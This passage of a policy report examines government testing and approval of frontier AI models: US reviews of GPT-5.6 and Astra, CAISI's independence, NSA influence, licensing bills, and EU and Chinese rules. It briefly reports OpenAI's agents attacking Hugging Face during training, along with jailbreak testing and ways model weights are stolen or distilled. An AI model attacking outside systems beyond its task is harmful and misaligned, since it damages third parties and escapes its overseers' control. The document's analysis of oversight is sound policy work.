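
A developer would have more trouble showing that the government suppressed speech. The books in Rhode Island were plainly speech, and Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken an advocacy group, but the White House asked for limits on GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do to computer networks. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That helps a developer that publishes code more than one that sells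 access to a model on its own servers. Even if releasing a closed model counts as speech, the government could say that it was regulating a dangerous function regardless of any message.

The doctrine would fit much better if officials used a review to demand changes in a model's political answers. The Center for American Progress fears this will happen, citing the administration's order against "woke AI", but has no evidence that it has.

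Someone would also have to sue, and OpenAI had little reason to fight a government whose goodwill it needed over a short delay. A customer shut out of a preview might try instead, since in *Bantam Books* the publishers sued, rather than the distributor that had given in. Such a customer could at least show what caused its exclusion, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited access at the government's request.

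### Delay, users and flaws

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First outside access | 26 June | 3 September |
| Wider release | 9 July | Planned for the following days |
| Reason for the limited first stage | White House request | OpenAI's safety decisions, by its own account |
| Organisations in the first stage | 20 reported on one cloud service; no published total | "A limited set" |
| Flaws publicly credited to the US review | None | None |

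The government caused most or all of GPT-5.6's 13-day delay. Altman wrote on 26 June that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". Whether the delay did more good than harm depends on who had access during it. Partners that run important networks could use the model to look for weaknesses before criminals had it. OpenAI objected that the restriction also kept the model from other defenders, and the reported numbers support the objection. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI also offered the preview through its own services, so the total may have been higher, but it was still a tiny fraction of the organisations with networks to defend.

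Outsiders cannot tell how much of Astra's delay was due to the government and how much to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods and does not mention the government's review.

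It is also unclear whether the June review improved GPT-5.6. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models before their general release, and OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions in time for publication. British testers and OpenAI itself found the jailbreaks that the company is known to have fixed around the launch. CAISI may well have found others, since it had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier. CAISI and OpenAI described those flaws publicly once they were fixed, without giving attackers a usable method. A similar account of GPT-5.6 would show whether the 13 days improved security.

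## Who the testers answer to

The US reviews of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra produced no published findings, so outsiders can judge them only by who ran the tests and who could influence the results. An evaluator can be independent in three ways. It is independent of the developer if the company cannot choose the tests, soften the findings or block their publication, and independent of political leaders if they cannot do so either. It is independent of the model's users in government if it is not part of an agency that wants the model for its own work. One kind of independence does not guarantee the others. For example, a public laboratory that takes no money from AI companies might still withhold a result to please a minister.

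### Access by agreement

The government funds CAISI, but CAISI needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. A developer that dislikes how CAISI treats it can withhold its next model, so the testers have a reason not to embarrass developers.

In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's testing agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department then took down its web page about the three new agreements without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* says this did not necessarily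 mean the programme had ended.

Hiring from developers can also compromise a tester. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as the centre's director after four days. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, says many people blame the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. A director's recent work for a developer is a reasonable concern, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of decisions about that company. If that explanation for the dismissal is right, it made the centre more dependent on politicians without reducing its reliance on developers.

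### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it was never fully independent of political leaders, and it became less independent during 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

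On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. This account comes from Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press was reporting by November that it had stopped. NIST's list of updates includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released after the reported instruction, and the joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain. The centre has also published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. But the list shows no evaluation of an American model from the same period. Khanna adds that, according to press reports, the centre no longer publishes findings on propaganda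 and censorship in Chinese models, although it was meant to study them under Trump's own action plan.

In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican senator Budd (2026) also objected to the pause. He argued that public findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible".

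In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, gives poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the official reason. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, then reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

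Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Defenders of the move say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent head since Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. An office so short of money and leadership could hardly have resisted political pressure from inside the Commerce Department either.

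There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding. If it changed one about an American model, outsiders would have no published report to check. The informal arrangement also leaves it unclear who approved a result and who should answer for it.

### The dispute with Britain

The White House also tried to control when British testers could see American models. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got a model, and called this the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". UK AISI had tested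 GPT-5.6 until its launch in July, so if the policy already existed, it had not completely prevented British testing before launch.

Given this request, Anthropic may have been deferring to the US government when it refused to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced that only some US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. Politico reported that the company appeared to be complying with the White House.

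The administration soon backed down, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented, so the reason for the change is unknown.

Britain's institute was better funded than its American counterpart and had a strong record of finding faults, but neither advantage protected its access to models. It depended on foreign companies whose own government could ask them to stop cooperating at any time. A British law requiring tests of every model sold in the country would not have solved this problem, because Mythos 5.1 was not offered there.

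The American request had some logic, since every additional organisation that holds a powerful hacking model is another place it could leak from. But it also had disadvantages for Americans. UK AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then worked to fix, which benefited users everywhere. CAISI publishes nothing about American models, so British reports are the best public source of government findings on them. A lasting ban on early British tests would have delayed or prevented some of those findings.

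### The NSA as judge and user

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA works with the Treasury and CISA on the classified benchmarks that set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director then makes the final decision on which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake in this process. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

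The NSA also wants to use the models itself. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and checking how well the model found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

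These uses could bias the agency's judgement. A low threshold would bring it more models early, so it has a reason to classify too many as dangerous. It also has less reason to ask a developer to weaken a model's skill at breaking into foreign networks before release if it values that skill.

No known decision shows either bias, and Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. But there is evidence that the NSA's desire for a model can outweigh an official finding of risk. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview in April even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

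There is still a good case for involving the NSA, because few other agencies know as much about breaking into networks, and testers without that knowledge could miss attacks that a model makes possible. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and defence. But Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. The NSA can contribute its expertise without having the final say.

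### What needs to stay secret

The August framework, which sets out how the review works, appears to be unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes a White House official who told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" such material. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September after receiving no records. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

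The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves, because attackers could use detailed hacking tasks as instructions and developers could train a model on them until its score meant little. Much of the other information in a review is less risky to publish.

| Information | Danger of publishing it | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Attackers learn from them; developers train on them | Outsiders cannot spot a faulty task |
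| Threshold for a covered model | A developer could aim to score just below it | Nobody outside can check that it applies equally to every company |
| A model's results | Attackers learn which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking | Defenders and customers have less warning |
| Procedure and deadlines | Very little | Companies and lawmakers outside the meetings have to guess |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | A rejected organisation cannot tell favouritism from a fair refusal |

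Recent practice suggests that the government can publish test results safely. CAISI has reported on the cyber abilities of Chinese models since June, and UK AISI published scores for Mythos Preview without revealing the most dangerous tasks in its tests. Developers may share less if they expect the results to be published, but the government could leave out trade secrets and delay its reports until developers have fixed the flaws.

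Publishing results also helps to catch errors. Readers could compare the American and British estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag only because both institutes published them, and could then ask which tests explained the difference. If the NSA's classified benchmarks contain a similar discrepancy, only people with security clearances can find it.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that reviews of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. This comparison supports releasing the rules and the reasons for decisions, but not the hacking tasks, which could help attackers in a way that a published crash test does not.

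The other worry is favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of a history of using regulatory power to pit companies against one another. The group has not identified a case of favouritism in the reviews, but the government does not publish which partners it chooses or why.

Secret rules also hamper people who must make their own decisions. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature was considering AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

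### Outside assessors

Liu's memo proposes that federally funded research and development centres do the testing. Government agencies pay for these centres, and universities or nonprofits usually run them. The four candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four already do classified work, and their contracts restrict what they can do for anyone else.

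The security agencies would still write the benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would test the model in isolation, keep full logs and send the Pentagon a classified report on whether the model exceeded the threshold for each benchmark, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would then decide. Federal agencies already buy cloud services in a similar way, with independent assessors checking security and an official accepting or rejecting the risk.

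The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would cost roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million after the first year. That is small compared with the possible damage from missing a dangerous model. But the estimates are rough, and Liu says the Pentagon and the centres would need to prepare formal ones.

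The plan would do most to make testers independent of developers, because the centres do not rely on developers for income. It would do less about the NSA's conflict of interest, because the centres would work for the Pentagon, the NSA's parent, and the memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". The director could also overrule a centre without the public knowing. Still, a written assessment from outside the NSA would make an inconvenient result harder to ignore, especially if the director had to explain any disagreement to Congress.

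Liu passes over CAISSI partly because its budget is too small for it to do the work in 30 days. This reason is weak because the plan needs new money anyway, and even the lowest first-year estimate is three times CAISSI's annual budget. The better reason is that the order keeps authority with the security agencies, and the research centres already have the cleared staff and secure buildings for classified tests.

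### Published criteria for partners

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. A partner would have to show that it does important work for critical infrastructure, can protect the model, and will keep records of its use. The public benefit of its early access would have to match the commercial advantage it gained. A partner could be a customer of the developer, but that could not be the reason for choosing it.

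An earlier federal programme shows why criteria matter. CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 without clear rules for membership, and its first members were mostly large technology and security companies. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how organisations could join.

Criteria for partners would be cheaper than new assessors, at an estimated $2.5 million to write and under $1 million a year to maintain. They would also reveal nothing useful to an attacker. But nobody can precisely measure public benefit against commercial advantage, so officials would have plenty of discretion in weighing them. The security requirement could also exclude the organisations that most need help finding their flaws, such as a small water company with weak defences. A better-protected partner might help such a company by running the model on its behalf.

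Officials could publish fair criteria and still apply them unfairly. So they would also need to give rejected applicants reasons and publish at least the number of partners in each industry. That would let outsiders look for signs of favouritism without giving thieves a list of targets.

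## Compulsory approval and inspection

So far, the US government has tested unreleased models only when their developers agreed. A law could remove that choice by forbidding a release until officials approve it, or by letting officials examine a model without its developer's consent. China already requires something close to approval for public AI services, the European Union has chosen inspection, and the US Congress has considered bills that use elements of both approaches.

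### What counts as a licence

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, granted by an authority that can refuse it. If officials have to accept every correctly completed form, the law requires only registration.

| Requirement | What the company does | Can it go ahead without officials' agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives its details for an official list | Yes, once it has sent the form |
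| Notification | Tells officials about a particular model or event | Yes, at once or after a waiting period |
| Inspection | Lets officials examine a model, records or premises | Yes, unless they use a separate power to stop it |
| Licence | Applies for permission and meets the conditions | No |

A notification rule with a waiting period, during which officials may object, is close to a licence requirement. But if an overworked office fails to act, the developer can release a model that nobody has examined, whereas a licence requirement would delay the release.

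### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include any general chatbot, need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the provider files its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, a company that builds an application on someone else's filed model only has to register it locally.

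Under Chinese law this is a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because a covered service must pass the assessment and have its filing accepted before it opens to the public.

The system has not kept large numbers of companies out of the market. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services by the end of 2025, of which 446 completed the process that year. The total reached 796 by 28 February 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, the regulator added 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868 if none has left the list. These lists contain only successful applications, so they don't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

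A national standard sets pass marks for the assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 types of risk and requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be free of all of them. To check this, an appendix suggests that the tester build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, update it every month, and draw at least 1,000 for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark.

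The appendix also describes two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. The other contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

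The test is mostly for controlling content. The appendix sets a minimum number of questions for each type of risk, 1,130 in total. Of these, 850 cover discrimination and violations of "socialist core values", a heading that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The rest cover topics such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical or financial information. None of the 31 types specifically mentions hacking, biological weapons or a model that escapes its operator's control, although "endangering national security" might cover some of these.

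The pass mark also suits content control better than catastrophic risk. A chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to one test question in ten may be tolerable if those answers are rude or politically awkward, but it would be disastrous if they were usable instructions for a biological weapon.

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, so publishing a model's weights seems to fall outside it. This matters for models such as Kimi K3, which attempted every hacking task that American and British testers set, despite its safeguards. Even if the standard had applied to Kimi K3's weights, a content test would have given officials no reason to object to its hacking abilities.

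Some of the standard's other requirements would be useful for frontier models anywhere. Providers must regularly check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, and reassess safety after important updates. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models often. Several of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

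### The European Union's right to inspect

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce the systemic risks. Under the same article, it must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware.

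None of this requires an official to approve a model before launch. The developer carries out the evaluation and chooses the launch date. If its judgement is poor, the public may have the model before the AI Office notices.

The AI Office can then demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, and finally order changes, up to restricting or withdrawing the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these three powers as designed to escalate.

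Under Article 92, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It also needs one of two grounds, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces. It may evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

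These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest developers that means the percentage, which exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. A company that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine, whereas Anthropic could legally turn down UK AISI's request to test Claude Mythos 5.1. But the Act's duties depend on a model reaching the European market, so a developer could largely avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model off that market.

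The AI Office prefers to start with discussion. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and expects to continue or intensify them now that it has formal powers. Dialogue may get faults fixed faster than a legal dispute would, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is productive or lenient. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, but it used another law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

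### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met required safety criteria. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) contains no such criteria and does not make release depend on the test results.

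The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer would have to take part in the testing programme and, on request, hand over material that may include code, training data and model weights. Releasing the system without meeting these duties would be illegal, whether by selling access or publishing the weights. The department would test the system under classified conditions, try to jailbreak it, and give the developer a report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release the system whatever risks the report identified.

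The bill makes inspection compulsory, but officials could use it to cause delay because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no clear limit on how much material the department may request. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more, and the developer would be breaking the law if it launched before answering. Collecting the weights of every frontier model would also give thieves and foreign spies a new target.

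The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum alone would hardly deter a large developer such as Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, because it would be less than 3 per cent of daily revenue.

The senators treat the programme partly as research for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

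### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it applies to models above the same 10^26 threshold but imposes more duties on richer developers. Each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

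| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by its launch; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

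The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, while the evaluator judges whether the company's safety practices are adequate. A company could pass the audit by closely following a weak plan.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require evaluators, but not models, to be licensed. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license evaluators after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to carry out its recommendations. This would give evaluators a reason to report faults even though the developers they assess would be hiring them.

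Under the House bill, evaluators could not veto a launch. If one concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. For less urgent dangers, the government would rely mainly on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which is the minimum fine in the Senate bill. Breaking an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day.

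The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build a dangerous model using less computing than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

### Politics in Congress

By September 2026 both bills had prominent supporters but no clear path to a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote after the summer's attacks by AI agents, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that there would be no action before a recess lasting until after the November election, and that President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will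 lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Senators John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, discussed a bill that would go further. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This power would be weaker than a licence requirement, because developers could release a model without permission unless the government acted to stop them. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the negotiators might not introduce a bill before the election.

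The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations had asked for stronger terms in a letter to Senate leaders, including mandatory government-set safety standards and compulsory independent evaluation. Anthropic circulated a narrower draft bill in October. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today.

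### What drug approval achieved, and what it cost

The usual model for an AI licence is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The most famous evidence for requiring approval is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market in 1960 and 1961. The official US count was 17 affected children, whose mothers had taken trial samples or pills from abroad.

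Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market without the modern approval system. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. She found the thalidomide data inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. Congress didn't require positive approval, or proof that a drug works, until 1962. Her success depended on knowing what to ask, and it supports inspection with a power to delay at least as much as it supports a full licence.

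The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the stricter law passed in 1962, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from it. His estimate probably overstates the law's effect, because the number was already falling before 1962 and other countries also saw declines. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked. But when a useful drug arrives late or never, nobody can identify the people harmed, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

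Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers and set target dates for decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of up to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

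These studies compare stricter with looser review, and slower with faster review, so they don't show what would happen without any approval system. They suggest that a shortage of reviewers caused much of the delay. An AI licensing system run by an office as poorly funded as CAISSI would probably be as slow as the FDA was in its slowest period.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome chosen in advance to measure, such as survival after five years. The FDA then approves the drug for a stated use. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and whose worst effects may come from a few people trying to misuse it. Unlike a drug's side effects, jailbreakers also adapt to get past testers.

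The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of weighing benefits against risks. Its evaluators would ask whether a developer's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug reviewers can often base this judgement on trials in the patients who would take the drug. Evaluators of a frontier model would have to compare a forecast of benefits across the whole economy with the small, unknown chance of a disaster, so a developer with optimistic forecasts could justify almost any risk.

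Models also change much faster than medicines. The FDA's usual target for a standard review is 10 months. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than fourfold during such a review. Defenders waiting for approval would have an old model while attackers used newer ones from elsewhere. A licensing office would also have to decide which updates need a new application. The FRONTIER Act leaves this kind of question to regulators, who would define a "substantial modification", with releasing weights and adding new features as examples.

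The hardest problem is that published weights can be copied. The FDA can close a factory and ask for a recall, and most patients get prescription drugs through doctors and pharmacies, but there are no such controls on published weights. This is a reason to decide before release, but it also limits what a national licence can achieve. Even if an American law stopped American developers from publishing weights, a Chinese developer could still put an equally capable model online.

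Drug law does have a useful rule for an earlier stage. A company must give the FDA its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A licence for release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A rule like the one for drug trials would have required OpenAI to explain beforehand how it would isolate and monitor its riskiest experiments. Officials would still have needed the skill to spot the weakness within 30 days.

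## Guarding models and preparing defenders

Rules about when a model may be released do not stop a thief from running a stolen copy. Governments therefore help developers guard their models and help other organisations prepare for what the models can do. The two tasks are linked because a theft can end the time defenders have to prepare.

### How a model gets stolen

An outsider can steal a model's weights by breaking into the computers of the developer, or of a cloud company or partner that holds a copy. An insider may be able to copy them without breaking in. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He had copied the files while he worked at Google, though they described its chips and data centres, not model weights.

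A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original but much cheaper to develop. Guarding the data centre does not help because the copier looks like a customer, so the developer has to spot suspicious accounts. The White House described such attacks by Chinese labs in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

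*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five security levels. A developer at a given level can probably stop the attackers in that row and the rows above it.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
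| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The study concluded that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly SL3 at best. The levels cover only weights, so others could still copy a model's abilities through distillation, even from a company at SL5.

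Developers can pay for better locks and more guards themselves, but it is much harder for them to learn which employee a foreign intelligence service has approached or which attack it is preparing. Governments can help most by warning developers of these threats and helping to vet staff.

### What the June memorandum orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. It replaced a Biden memorandum and gave agencies 120 days to change their buying processes so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure no company can disable a model that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Where the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

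Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and sharing threat intelligence. The government could therefore keep exchanging warnings with a developer whose products it had otherwise stopped buying, since a company that has quarrelled with the Pentagon may still hold model weights that foreign spies want.

Section 4(c), which deals with theft, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Officials may offer threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help vetting staff, shared research, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. The section mentions distillation by name.

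A developer can decline all of this help. The memorandum orders baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies, but not for every company that trains a frontier model. The EU's AI Act makes such protection a legal duty, while the American approach relies on developers' self-interest. That self-interest is strong but incomplete, because a theft would cost the developer money, but some of the harm from a stolen hacking model would fall on people who were never its customers.

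Outsiders can't easily tell whether the partnerships have made any model safer. The memorandum does not require officials to disclose them, and a further annex is classified. Officials could at least say how many developers take part without revealing any particular defence.

### Early access and the clearinghouse

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. It had about 50 partners by late May and later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. OpenAI also gives selected defenders access to its cyber models through its Daybreak programme.

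Both programmes provide ways to find flaws. The government's clearinghouse is meant to sort and pass on what people find. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse should prevent several teams from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which to fix first.

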